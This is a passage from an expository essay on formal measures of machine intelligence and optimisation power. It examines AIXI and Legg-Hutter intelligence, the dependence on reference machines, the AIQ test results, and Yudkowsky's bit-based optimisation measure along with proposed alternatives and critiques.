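Hutter had already described the agent that maximises this measure and named it AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, giving simpler ones higher probability. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments in which that observation was likely and lowers the probability of the others. Before each action, it considers every possible future in all these environments and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

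The two-coin game illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose only two environments are possible, one with fair coins and one with coins that land heads nine times in ten. Suppose also that the biased game takes 5 more bits to describe, so AIXI starts by treating fair coins as 2⁵ = 32 times as likely. The chance of two heads is 0.25 with fair coins and 0.81 with biased ones, so each double head divides the odds on fair coins by 3.24. After two double heads in a row, the odds still favour fair coins by about 3 to 1, and AIXI keeps guessing one head. After three, the odds are roughly even, and it switches to guessing two.

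Nobody can run AIXI, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in general. This is partly because no program can always tell whether another program will ever finish. Even if someone supplied the complexities, planning over all possible futures would take far too long. Legg and Hutter say there might be a limit on how high a computable agent can score. They add that if someone proved such a limit and humans scored above it, this would show that something in people is uncomputable.

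### An invented case with three environments

Suppose there are only three environments. Agent A earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the other two, and agent B does the reverse. We can calculate their scores on two reference machines, M and N, which assign different complexities to the same environments.

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Complexity on M | Weight on M | Complexity on N | Weight on N |
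|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.031 | 5 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.25 |
| **A's score** | | | | **0.25** | | **0.001** |
| **B's score** | | | | **0.032** | | **0.281** |

On machine M, A scores almost eight times as much as B, despite failing in two out of three environments. With the same agents on machine N, B scores almost 300 times as much as A.

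Switching from one universal machine to another changes Kolmogorov complexities by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. In this case the constant need only be 8 bits. A difference of 8 bits hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a million-bit file, but the Legg-Hutter formula uses complexity as an exponent, so the same difference can multiply or divide an environment's weight by 256.

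### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference machine can change which agent ranks higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

Hibbard proved that without some such restriction the measure can favour any environment we like. To favour chess, we take any universal machine and build a new one on which the one-bit program "1" produces chess. Each of the old machine's programs still works, but only with ten zeros in front of it, and all other programs do nothing. Chess now has a weight of 1/2, while all the other environments together have a weight of at most 1/1,024 because their programs are ten bits longer. The new machine is still universal, but an agent's score on it is almost exactly half its reward at chess, so Deep Blue would come close to the maximum.

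Hutter himself later helped prove a worse result, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). For any routine a program could follow, such as always taking the same action, Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that gives a great deal of weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the routine. If the agent ever departs from it, the reward is zero forever, an outcome they call "hell".

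Suppose AIXI assigns this environment a hundred times the probability of all the normal ones together. If it breaks with the routine, its expected reward is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, even if the normal environments would then give the maximum reward. So it sticks to the routine as long as the expected reward for doing so is more than 0.01. It also never gets evidence of its mistake, because the two kinds of environment look exactly alike until it breaks with the routine.

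AIXI built on one reference machine can therefore score as close as we like to the minimum on another. For any computable agent, we can also choose a machine on which it scores as close as we like to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter also construct a machine on which AIXI rates every action equally. Suppose AIXI plans only its first 100 actions, each of which is a 0 or a 1. The machine uses a 100-bit string to determine which of these actions to flip, and it gives every such string equal weight, so on average no action is better than any other. They concede that this machine is unnatural, since even its shortest program is more than 100 bits long.

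A bad choice of reference machine does much less harm to a system that only predicts than to an agent. The predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly, so a bad choice causes only a limited number of extra errors. An agent never learns what would have happened if it had acted differently. In 2007, Legg and Hutter reported proofs that AIXI eventually performs optimally in several standard classes of problem, including bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. Leike and Hutter later found that we can't say AIXI succeeds in every bandit problem without further assumptions about the reference machine.

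Other researchers have proposed making AIXI explore more, or making it optimistic about actions it hasn't tried. This could get AIXI to try actions it would otherwise avoid because they might lead to hell, but it wouldn't settle which machine we should use to score other agents.

The usual reply is that the machines in these proofs are contrived and a sensible person would pick a natural one, but "natural" is hard to define. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring that a short program be enough to simulate the chosen machine on some standard machine, or the standard machine on the chosen one. This would exclude the bad machines, but someone would first have to choose the standard machine.

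Hibbard's more practical suggestion is to write the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, because numbers describe much of the physical world, and to set upper and lower limits on program length so that no single environment dominates. This would probably make a better test for machines that have to work in our world, but we could no longer claim that the weights come from the theory of computation alone, free of anyone's preferences.

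Appealing to a natural machine therefore answers the objection that the measure is useless, but not the objection that it is relative. Once people agree on a machine, the formula ranks agents, and small differences between reasonable machines may not matter much, but an agent still has no universal intelligence independent of that agreement.

### The weight on simple environments

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) objects that the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments. He points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The figure of 100 doesn't hold for every reference machine, because some have no programs that short. Hibbard's similar point, that a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of the score, does hold for all of them.

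Some concentration of weight is unavoidable, because if infinitely many weights add up to 1 or less, only finitely many of them can be large. Long programs have lower individual weights, but there are more of them, which partly offsets the difference. When Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated programs at random in a very simple language, just over 60 per cent of the usable ones had more than ten symbols.

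Hibbard's further objection is harder to answer. Occam's razor is a reason to prefer short answers, but the programs in this formula are the questions put to the agent. He argues that longer programs are harder questions, so they might well deserve more weight. He also acknowledges that we may want to weight environments by how likely they are to occur, which would favor shorter programs because they are more likely to arise by chance.

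Alexander instead counts each environment as a vote for whichever agent earns more reward there, regardless of the margin. He defends ignoring the margin by noting that for any environment there is another just like it with all the rewards multiplied by 10,000. In the invented case, B would win by two votes to one on either machine. With infinitely many votes, though, "majority" has no obvious meaning, so we need a rule for which sets of votes are large enough to win.

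Mathematicians have proved that suitable voting rules exist in which no single environment decides every election, and that nobody can write one down. Alexander accepts that his method can't be used for calculations. Two rules can also rank the same agents differently, so the method still depends on an arbitrary choice, now of a voting rule instead of a machine.

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, criticize the principle behind the weights. They welcome judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments. But they think the appeal to Occam's razor is misguided, because "simplicity" is vague and they know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. They argue that scientists find both, since elementary particles combine into galaxies, and people into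 firms and nations. They accept that simplicity can be useful and well defined for comparing how much computation different algorithms need.

Legg and Hutter's definition of simplicity is exact once someone has chosen the reference machine, so the charge of vagueness doesn't really apply to them. But they are open to the other charge, that they favor simple environments without evidence that these are more common. They say that people generally consider Occam's razor rational and that intelligence tests reward it, which may be true but isn't evidence of how common simple environments are. The success of short physical laws is some evidence about our own world, but the formula also covers every other computable world.

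Dominitz and Manski prefer to start from decision theory, where the first step is to discard any option that is never better than some other option and is sometimes worse. This step needs no weights on environments, but Leike and Hutter prove that it eliminates no agent when all computable environments are considered. Roughly, whatever an agent does, some environment rewards exactly that. So ranking agents across all computable environments requires weights, and Occam's razor is at least a definite proposal for choosing them.

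### Turning the formula into a test

Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so any practical test has to use a substitute. The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague published in 1998, uses a version that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. It asks people or machines to complete sequences of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j has complexity 9, and the next letter is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has complexity 12. It interleaves a, z, y, x with a, c, e, so the next letter is g. Legg and Hutter report that the test gave reasonable results with people, but object that the test-taker only watches and never acts.

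In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) set out to design an interactive test for any animal, human or machine, however fast or slow. They call it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any time and still have a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test adapts to the agent's level, so a strong agent doesn't spend all its time on trivial environments. Their definition of intelligence also gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter's does, which partly answers Alexander's complaint. But they say the test measures general intelligence only if it draws its environments from "unbiased universal machines", so they still have to choose a machine.

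Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula in their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generate programs at random, let the agent interact with each one, and average its rewards. The average needs no separate weighting, because a random process is less likely to produce any particular long program than any particular short one.

Legg and Veness use BF as their reference machine. BF is a programming language with eight symbols, for operations such as adding 1 to a memory cell or repeating a loop. They added a symbol that writes a random value. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's actions and writes a reward from −100 to +100 and an observation. They discard any program that runs for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, which removes about a tenth of the programs. They also run each program twice, once with the signs of the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting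 at random scores zero.

They tested these agents:

- Random picks its actions at random.
- Freq usually picks the action with the best average reward so far, and ignores its observations.
- Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) are versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI. It models the environment from a limited stretch of recent history, and simulates a sample of possible futures because it can't consider all of them.

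When each trial lasted 100,000 cycles, the scores rose in exactly that order, with MC-AIXI at the top. All the learners did worse in shorter trials, where MC-AIXI no longer ranked first. Legg and Veness couldn't modify it to score as highly in short trials. They concluded that MC-AIXI is slow to learn its more complex model of the world but ends up the most powerful.

MC-AIXI's score rose steadily as it was allowed to simulate more futures. Giving it a longer history to work from seemed to stop helping beyond a length of 8, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

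MC-AIXI's result is impressive for an approximation of an agent that nobody can build. It beat standard learning programs in environments that nobody had designed for it, but it needed far more computation than they did. Legg and Veness ran each of the other agents on 10,000 sampled programs, but didn't do this for MC-AIXI because it would have taken too much computation. The comparison dates from 2011 and includes no language models.

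The results are encouraging but limited evidence for the AIQ test. Legg and Veness judged it by whether it ranked the agents as they expected, and a different ranking would have meant something was wrong. But a measure should also rank agents when we don't already know the answer, and this experiment can't show how well AIQ would do that.

Legg and Veness also tested whether the choice of reference machine matters in practice. They changed the number of tape symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, and swapped the order of the reward and the observation. The results were much the same. This gives the natural-machine reply some support, but these are all small changes to one language. Legg and Veness admit that they have only one data point, although they find it hopeful that BF was the first machine they tried.

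In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave people and a simple Q-learning program the same interactive test. Each test environment had only 3, 6 or 9 states, which were randomly connected, and the rewards and punishments moved along a fixed random path. According to Legg and Veness, the people did no better than the program.

Legg and Hutter had wondered whether something like this might happen, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments caused the result, because their simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. When they looked through the environments generated by their own test, they similarly found that many with programs of about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible.

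The test probably left out most of what people are good at learning. A test drawn from random programs contains few of the regularities that people rely on, such as solid objects, familiar places and other people with aims of their own. A believer in the measure could instead accept the result and say that people are less general than they think. That explanation is less likely, because the Q-learning program only keeps a table of values, and nobody would expect it to learn chess by watching a game or work out how a beaver builds a dam.

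## Can optimisation power be measured in bits, whatever the goal?

Legg and Hutter's formula needs a reward signal in every environment and a weighted sum over infinitely many environments. Yudkowsky's measure can score a single outcome in the actual world. It needs a preference ordering over the possible outcomes and a baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if no optimiser acts.

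### From a ranking to a number

Yudkowsky first described the method in September 2008, in *Optimization*, using a Toyota Corolla as his example. The car contains roughly 10^29 atoms, and almost no other arrangement of them would be a vehicle. Even rearranging only the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always make the car worse. Better cars are possible, but Yudkowsky measures how few of the possible arrangements are at least as good as the Corolla.

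To score an outcome x, we collect every outcome that the agent ranks at least as high, including x itself. We add up their baseline probabilities and take minus the base-2 logarithm:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, if no optimiser acts).

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and the agent gets the second-best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the chance of doing as well without an optimiser is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. Each extra bit halves that chance, so 20 bits corresponds to about one in a million.

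Scores for independent tasks add up. An agent that gets a one-in-four result in one task and a one-in-eight result in another has done something with a probability of 1/32, which is 2 + 3 = 5 bits. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* noticed that an agent can therefore raise its score by repeating a task. A machine that solves a 3-bit puzzle twice scores 6 bits, although it is no better at puzzles than before. Averaging the score over runs avoids this.

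The formula doesn't use utility numbers, so their arbitrary zero and unit don't matter. A commuter who gets the best of eight equally likely arrival times scores 3 bits, and so does a gardener who gets the best of eight equally likely harvests. We can compare their scores without deciding how much an earlier arrival is worth relative to a better harvest. This is the measure's main attraction for Yudkowsky, who wanted to compare minds with different goals.

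Equal scores don't show equal ability, though, because the goal limits how high a score can go. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads. It can score about 1 bit at most, even if it vaporises the coin and builds machinery around the sun to check that the coin is gone. A system with no ability can also score above zero. One that picks at random among eight equally likely outcomes averages about 1.1 bits, because only the worst outcome scores zero.

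### Evidence that an optimiser is present

The score also measures how surprising such a good result should be if we believe there is no optimiser. Yudkowsky connects this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose we put the odds that someone is rigging a raffle at 1 to 1,000, and then the suspect gets a 10-bit result. Without rigging, a result that good has a probability of 1/1,024. If a rigger would certainly have achieved it, the odds rise to about even.

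As a commenter objected, the bits measure only how unlikely a result would be without an optimiser. To use Bayes' rule properly, we also need the probability of the result with one. If we knew that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence that no optimiser was present. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) argues that the definition therefore only describes how we would infer anything, and can't be used to track the pace of AI development.

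We also need to identify the optimiser's goal without inventing one to fit the result, as with the lottery machine. Yudkowsky's test is whether including a goal shortens the total description of what happened. If someone claims that a mind wanted one particular string of thirty coin tosses, naming the string takes 30 bits, so the description gets no shorter. A goal inferred from early results does shorten it when we can use that goal to predict later ones.

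Even a simple goal may add nothing to our description of a system. If a coin always lands heads, we can describe that without saying it wants to. Goals are useful when we can predict the result but not the steps. A person playing Deep Blue can be fairly sure of losing even if they can't predict its moves. Yudkowsky adds that we can sometimes recognise optimisation without knowing the final goal. If we found alien machinery wired with superconducting cables, we could tell that something had optimised the cables to carry electricity, even if we didn't know what the electricity was for.

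### Ten million bits from a short program

A commenter named Toby tested the measure on two tasks. In one, a system must output ten million identical bits. In the other, it must output ten million bits that make a nice song when played as an MP3 file. Only two strings solve the first task, so a random string succeeds with probability 2/2^10,000,000, and a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings make a nice song, so the song scores lower. Yet writing a song takes much more work than printing ten million zeros, which a few lines of code can do.

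Yudkowsky replied that the first task only seems easy because we immediately see a short program that solves it. If we had to submit random guesses to a sealed box that returned pass or fail, we would find the song sooner. He can imagine a mind that sings MP3s easily but struggles over each bit of the first task. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he suggests asking a higher-level question, which is how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches the space. He thinks "impressiveness" is a complicated human notion that we should build from the simpler one. For example, Deep Blue has to optimise every game afresh, but its programmers only had to create it once.

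This is a fair account of why our intuitions differ from the score, but it means accepting that the score doesn't measure difficulty. Another commenter pointed out that the box could give marks out of ten instead of pass or fail. The zeros would then be easy to find by changing a few bits at a time, but the song would still be hard to find. The number of bits depends on how many solutions there are, not on whether anything leads the searcher towards them. Exhaustive search can also get the maximum score, which is one reason Yudkowsky wants to divide the bits by the resources used.

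A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gives a purer example. It compares finding the answer to a sum with finding true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true, a problem for which no known method is always fast. We can set up the two tasks so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed in each. A pocket calculator that does the first then gets the same score as a machine that can always do the second quickly, even though such a machine would transform computer science.

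Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, define difficulty in a way that makes Yudkowsky's reply more exact. They consider every program that solves the problem and take the lowest value of

length of the program in bits + log₂(number of steps it runs for).

The program must also print a proof that its answer is right. Otherwise the best program would usually just print the answer, and every problem with a short answer would count as easy.

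Alpcan and colleagues use the example of finding where 3x² + x is highest between −1 and 1, to within 0.001. A program that doesn't use the formula's shape has to check about 2,000 points, which is about 11 bits of blind search. A little calculus shows that only −1, −1/6 and 1 need checking, and the answer is 1. They prove that the difficulty is never much more than the bits of blind search, apart from a fixed term and a term for listing the points, and that it can be far less. If we apply the same idea to the ten million zeros, the roughly ten million steps needed to print them add only 23 bits to the length of a short program and its proof.

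This definition separates easy problems from hard ones much better than Yudkowsky's bits do. But it scores only problems, so we would still need a way to score the agents that solve them. It also relies on program lengths measured on a reference machine. Alpcan and colleagues call the choice of machine inessential, but a difference of a few dozen bits between machines would be much larger than the entire difficulty score of an 11-bit problem.

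### Choosing the baseline

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observed that pressing a button that brings about the best world you could wish for scores vastly more bits than pressing one that gets you a taco, even though both take the same effort. Similarly, a fool who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account gains more optimisation power than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

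We could try to fix this by changing the baseline, but the baseline would then have to include how hard everything is to get, which is close to what we wanted to measure. If the wonderful button is within easy reach, for example, the wonderful world might not be so improbable, just as a taco is more likely in Berkeley than in the desert. The commenter concluded that finding the right baseline is "the entire problem".

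A room-tidying robot shows how much the score depends on the baseline. If its owner thinks the room would have a 1/2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. If the owner has a flatmate who would have tidied the room on one day in four, the same tidy room scores 2 bits. We could also ignore what would have happened and count possible arrangements. If there are 100 objects that could each be in any of ten places, and only one arrangement is tidy, the robot scores 332 bits.

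Counting arrangements can give absurd results, though it sounds like the most objective method. Suppose an ordering puts "the laws of physics hold" at the top, and below it lists a huge number of ways of breaking them. If each counts equally, a stone lying on the ground is a very powerful optimiser. So the baseline has to reflect what would really have happened.

The baseline describes the room without the robot, so the owner can be certain of what the robot will do and still score it at 11 bits. Instead of imagining that baseline, the owner can set up the same messy room twice and leave the robot out once. Some critics dislike the measure because they think it makes the score depend on somebody's beliefs. They argue that the robot's power would vanish for a person who knew everything about the robot, since the tidy room would not surprise them, but this misreads the measure by including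 the robot in the baseline.

That experiment works because we can lift the robot out of the room. A baseline is harder to build when a friend is driving us to the airport. We expect to arrive on time whichever turns she takes, because we know she is trying to get there. To build the baseline, we have to forget that she is trying but keep everything else we know about cars and roads. We could imagine her turning at random at every junction, or an empty car that never leaves the kerb. Either way, we must first decide which part of the world is the agent.

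Alex Altair, a researcher who has worked on a general theory of optimisation, accepts that the baseline depends on the question. In *Draft* (2023), an unfinished introduction to the subject, he imagines dropping probes onto a foggy planet. They roll a long way and end up in clusters, which is surprising until we learn that the planet is covered in craters. Someone who already knows about the craters expects the probes to roll to the bottom, and so credits them with fewer bits of optimisation.

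When two agents have the same goal, any baseline that gives every outcome some chance will rank them in the same order. If one robot leaves the room tidier than another, it always scores higher. But the baseline can change the ranking of agents with different goals, which are the agents that bits were meant to compare. A chess program with a 5-bit win, for example, scores below the robot if the owner lives alone and above it if there is a flatmate.

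### How much better?

Suppose three outcomes are equally likely at the baseline, and are worth 0, 3 and 4 to an agent. The agent can either take the outcome worth 3 for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 4. The certain outcome has an expected utility of 3, and the gamble has 2. But an outcome worth at least 3 has a baseline probability of 2/3, so the certain outcome scores 0.58 bits. The gamble scores 0 bits half the time and 1.58 bits the other half, for an average of 0.79. The gamble therefore scores higher despite its lower expected utility. The scores would be the same if the middle outcome were worth 3.99, because the measure uses only the order of the outcomes.

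*How to measure optimisation power* makes a related objection about danger. If an AI finds a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, we have no reason to fear it. One reply was that a measure of power should behave this way, since the gain is small only because the world leaves so little room for improvement. That is right if we want to know how strong the AI is, but it doesn't help us work out what the AI will change.

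Yudkowsky had already recognised that an ordering isn't enough for judging gambles. In *Optimization* he proposes using a utility function and asking what share of the possible plans have at least as much expected utility as the one being judged. If the only plans are the three sure outcomes and the gamble, and all four count equally, the sure 3 is second-best and scores 1 bit, while the gamble is third and scores 0.42 bits. This puts them in the right order, but now somebody has to list the plans and weight them. The judge may also know less than the agent, in which case a clever plan will look poor. Yudkowsky says the main sign of this would be an agent that keeps doing better than the judge expected.

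*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include utilities directly in the bit count. It measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculates the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the example, all of it comes from outcomes worth 3 or more, so the sure 3 scores zero bits and the gamble averages 0.40, which is still the wrong order.

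An impossible outcome shouldn't affect the scores, but adding one with a utility of −1,000 also changes them. The post says this can push a score as low as we like, but by its own formula the score for the sure 3 rises from 0 to 0.58 bits. As the impossible outcome gets worse, the scores return to Yudkowsky's.

### Six requirements

By August 2023 the search for a better formula had led to a list of six formal requirements. Write p for the baseline distribution, q for the distribution of outcomes that an action produces, and u for the utility function. The score may depend on all three, and it should meet these conditions:

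1. Small changes in p, q or u make only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
4. The score is zero if the action leaves expected utility where it was at the baseline.
5. An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. If an agent chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, its score is the average of their scores, and likewise for any other odds.

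Yudkowsky's measure meets the conditions on multiplying, adding and mixing, and fails the other three. It fails the condition on small changes because the score changes only when the ranking of outcomes changes. Suppose the agent gets the outcome worth 4, which scores 1.58 bits, and the value of the middle outcome gradually rises from 3. The score stays at 1.58 bits until the two outcomes tie, then drops to 0.58.

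Any measure that meets all six conditions must have the form

(expected utility under q − expected utility under p) / s,

where s is a positive number that sets the unit. It can depend on the baseline and the utility function, but not on the action.

By the condition on mixing, an action's score must be the average of the scores v of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Because higher expected utility must always mean a higher score, averages of v rank all gambles exactly as averages of u do. By John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem on expected utility, two utility functions that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their zero and their unit, so v is u on a different scale. The fourth condition puts the zero at the baseline, leaving only the unit to choose.

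So the six conditions give back little more than expected utility. A clever choice of unit might still make the result interesting, but the choice is difficult because comparisons between agents depend on it. Suppose one agent wants a fair coin to land heads and makes sure that it does. Another wants a prize that it would get one time in 1,000 at the baseline, and gets it half the time. Each agent values success at 1 and failure at 0.

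One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested two possible units. The first is the standard deviation of utility at the baseline, which gives the coin agent a score of 1 and the prize agent about 16. The second is the distance from the baseline to the best possible result, which gives the coin agent 1 and the prize agent 0.5. Both units are sensible, but they rank the agents in opposite orders.

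We could also reject some of the conditions. Somebody who wants to earn as much as possible could take a menial job, or rob a stranger at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, the fifth condition requires us to count taking it as more optimisation, even if the robbery is harder to pull off. We have reason to accept that if we want to give credit only for useful achievements, but not if we think optimisation power is about achieving difficult things.

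### Garrabrant's least disturbance

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that drops the condition on mixing. It starts with how much an action disturbs the world, whether or not the disturbance is useful. The agent then gets credit only for the smallest disturbance that would have raised expected utility by the same amount.

To measure disturbance, the proposal uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to say how far one probability distribution is from another:

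D(p‖p′) = Σ p(x) × log₂(p(x) / p′(x)).

The score is the lowest value of D(p‖p′) among all distributions p′ with at least as much expected utility as the action achieved. If the action lowered expected utility, the score is minus the smallest disturbance needed to return it to the baseline level.

In the example with values 0, 3 and 4, the agent that takes the sure 3 has changed the world a great deal, because it has ruled out two of the three outcomes. But it could have got the same expected utility by moving a probability of 1/6 from the worst outcome to the best. That shift amounts to only 0.14 bits, which is the agent's score. The gamble is slightly worse than the baseline and scores −0.02. Both the order and the signs of these scores are right.

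D(p‖p′) is infinite whenever p′ gives zero probability to an outcome that was possible at the baseline. An agent that guarantees the outcome worth 4 rules out the other two, so its score is infinite. If we swap the two distributions in the formula, the agent scores 1.58 bits, the same as on Yudkowsky's measure. The proposal allows other ways of measuring disturbance, so a user would have to choose one, and would still need a baseline.

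### Wentworth's code

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth converts utilities into bits in another way. A good code gives short labels to common messages, as Morse code uses a single dot for "e". Wentworth imagines a code that gives short labels to the states of the world an agent wants. If a builder wants a house, the code gives a finished house a short label and piles of lumber long ones, so building the house makes the world shorter to describe in that code.

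We construct the code by giving each outcome a probability proportional to 2^u, where u is its utility. Outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 get probabilities of 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25. The ideal length of an outcome's label, in bits, is minus log₂ of its probability, so the three labels are 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits long. Each extra unit of utility shortens the label by one bit. An agent that minimises the expected length of the label therefore makes the same choices as one that maximises expected utility.

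This makes Wentworth's account consistent with expected utility, but *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that his bits are then just units of utility. If we multiply all the utilities by 10, the agent wants the same things but saves ten times as many bits. The table compares the two choices on each measure.

| Measure | Sure 3 | Equal chances of 0 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 3 | 2 |
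| Yudkowsky's bits | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Gain over the baseline, in standard deviations | 0.39 | −0.20 |
| Garrabrant's bits | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Bits saved in Wentworth's code | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| The same with utilities multiplied by 10 | 6.67 | −3.33 |

Wentworth mainly wanted to understand what a utility function means, rather than to compare agents. He shows that the expected length of the description splits into two parts: how unpredictable the world is, and how far the world is from the picture of it built into the code. If an agent can't change the unpredictability, maximising utility amounts to making the world look as much like that picture as possible. This may well be useful for the theory of agents, but we can't use it to determine whether a chess program is more powerful than a tidying robot.

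### Is an ordering enough?

Altair would leave utilities out. In his view, optimisation happens whenever a system's state moves up an ordering over time. The ordering is "emphatically not a utility function", and it need not reflect anyone's preferences. Evolution optimises without an explicit target, and so does a crater where probes collect at the bottom. When a commenter suggested that a solar flare would also count, Altair was happy to accept this, because he regards agents as a special kind of optimiser and wants to understand the general kind first.

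He had changed his mind since 2012, when he tried to define optimisation power by how fast expected utility grows in proportion to its current size. That measure depends on where we put the zero on the utility scale. A rise from 1 to 2 doubles the utility, but if we add 100 to every utility, the same rise is from 101 to 102, or about 1 per cent.

*Draft* returns to Yudkowsky's bits and adds a second score for change, which is the bits of the later state minus the bits of the earlier one. With eight equally likely states, a system that moves from the fourth-best to the second-best goes from 1 bit to 2 and gains 1. A system that stays where it is gains nothing, however good its position. This deals with one weakness of the original measure, under which a system gets full credit for starting near the top.

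Altair agrees that an ordering can't settle every choice, as the commuter's bus and train showed. In his example, an agent ranks five states from A, the worst, to E, the best, and has to choose between two gambles. One gives it a 30 per cent chance of B and a 70 per cent chance of D, and the other gives it a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of E. He concludes that agents need utility functions because they choose between gambles, while optimisation in general needs only the ordering.

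*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that an ordering of outcomes isn't enough to compare agents. Most interesting environments are uncertain, so what an agent achieves is a gamble over outcomes, and an ordering of outcomes doesn't always determine which of two gambles is better. Even without chance, we have to decide when to measure the outcome, because one agent might briefly reach a wonderful state and then lose it, while another stays at a fairly good one.

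The 2024 post considers averaging Altair's bits. If the five states are equally likely at the baseline, the first gamble averages 1.02 bits and the second 1.39, so the second scores higher. But averaging treats the bits as a utility function. E is always exactly 1 bit above D, and D 1.32 bits above A, however much the agent values each state. If the agent badly wants to avoid A, it would be right to take the first gamble, yet it would score lower for doing so.

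*Defining optimization*, a wiki page on this kind of research, says that no formal definition of an optimising system is currently accepted, although people feel they know one when they see it. Altair's ordering works well for a crater or a rocket, where we can see how high the final state ranks. For an agent that has to take risks, we need to know how much it cares about each outcome, so we again have to choose a unit before comparing it with an agent that wants something else.

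## How should a measure count the resources and experience a system uses?

Yudkowsky included efficiency in his definition of intelligence largely because evolution needs so many trials. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he argues that human engineers would produce far better designs than biology if they had the same 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments. He proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used, because optimisation power alone does not measure how much work went into a result.

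### Bits per operation

Robin Hanson objected that this division made little sense. Yudkowsky agreed that it was a very naive method and gave a counterexample. One mind gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion computing operations, and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, in the same domain and with the same goal. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed.

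Comparing them with blind guessing shows why. A guesser needs about 2^40 tries, or 1.1 trillion, to hit a 40-bit outcome. If each try takes one operation, the first mind is hardly better than a guesser. An 80-bit outcome would take a guesser 2^80 tries, about 600 billion times the second mind's two trillion operations. Doubling the number of guesses adds only one bit, so a mind that doubles its operations and gains 40 bits is doing something very different from guessing.

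Dividing by resources also favours trivial programs. A program that picks the larger of two numbers scores 1 bit in perhaps ten operations, so its ratio is 2.5 billion times that of either mind.

One of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that efficiency belongs in the definition. He imagined a supercomputer that thinks like a third-grader and a phone that thinks like a second-grader on a thousandth of the resources. Most people would still call the supercomputer more intelligent. Another reader pointed out that we don't know how either of Yudkowsky's two minds would do with the other's resources. The first might reach 80 bits if it had two trillion operations, or it might gain nothing from them.

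### Hanson's production function

Hanson's alternative would answer that question. Economists use a production function to relate output on a task to the inputs. For a bakery, it gives the number of loaves for each combination of bakers, ovens and flour, so the owner can work out how many more loaves another baker would add with the same ovens. For a mind, the inputs might be computing time, memory and data. Hanson admitted it would be hard to group so many kinds of tasks and inputs, and to decide which features of a system count as its intelligence.

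Yudkowsky replied that finding the extra output from an extra unit of input also requires division, and is hardly less naive than his own ratio. This isn't a strong reply, because a production function gives the output at every level of input, while his ratio is a single number.

His other objections are better. Bakers can count loaves because one loaf is as good as another, but two copies of the same file are worth about as much as one. Economists would normally compare such different things by their market prices. But those prices depend on the judgment of traders, who may be foolish, and we can't use an economy's own prices to measure that economy's intelligence. We can't rely on a mind's own choices either. If it treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processing, memory may be that valuable, or the mind may be bad at using its processors.

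Yudkowsky conceded that he was really ranking minds by "superior performance with the same resources", which may give only a partial ordering, where some pairs of minds can't be ranked. The invented systems in this table illustrate this.

| Cost per task | A solves | B solves | C solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| $10 | 50% | 45% | 70% |
| $100 | 55% | 80% | 85% |

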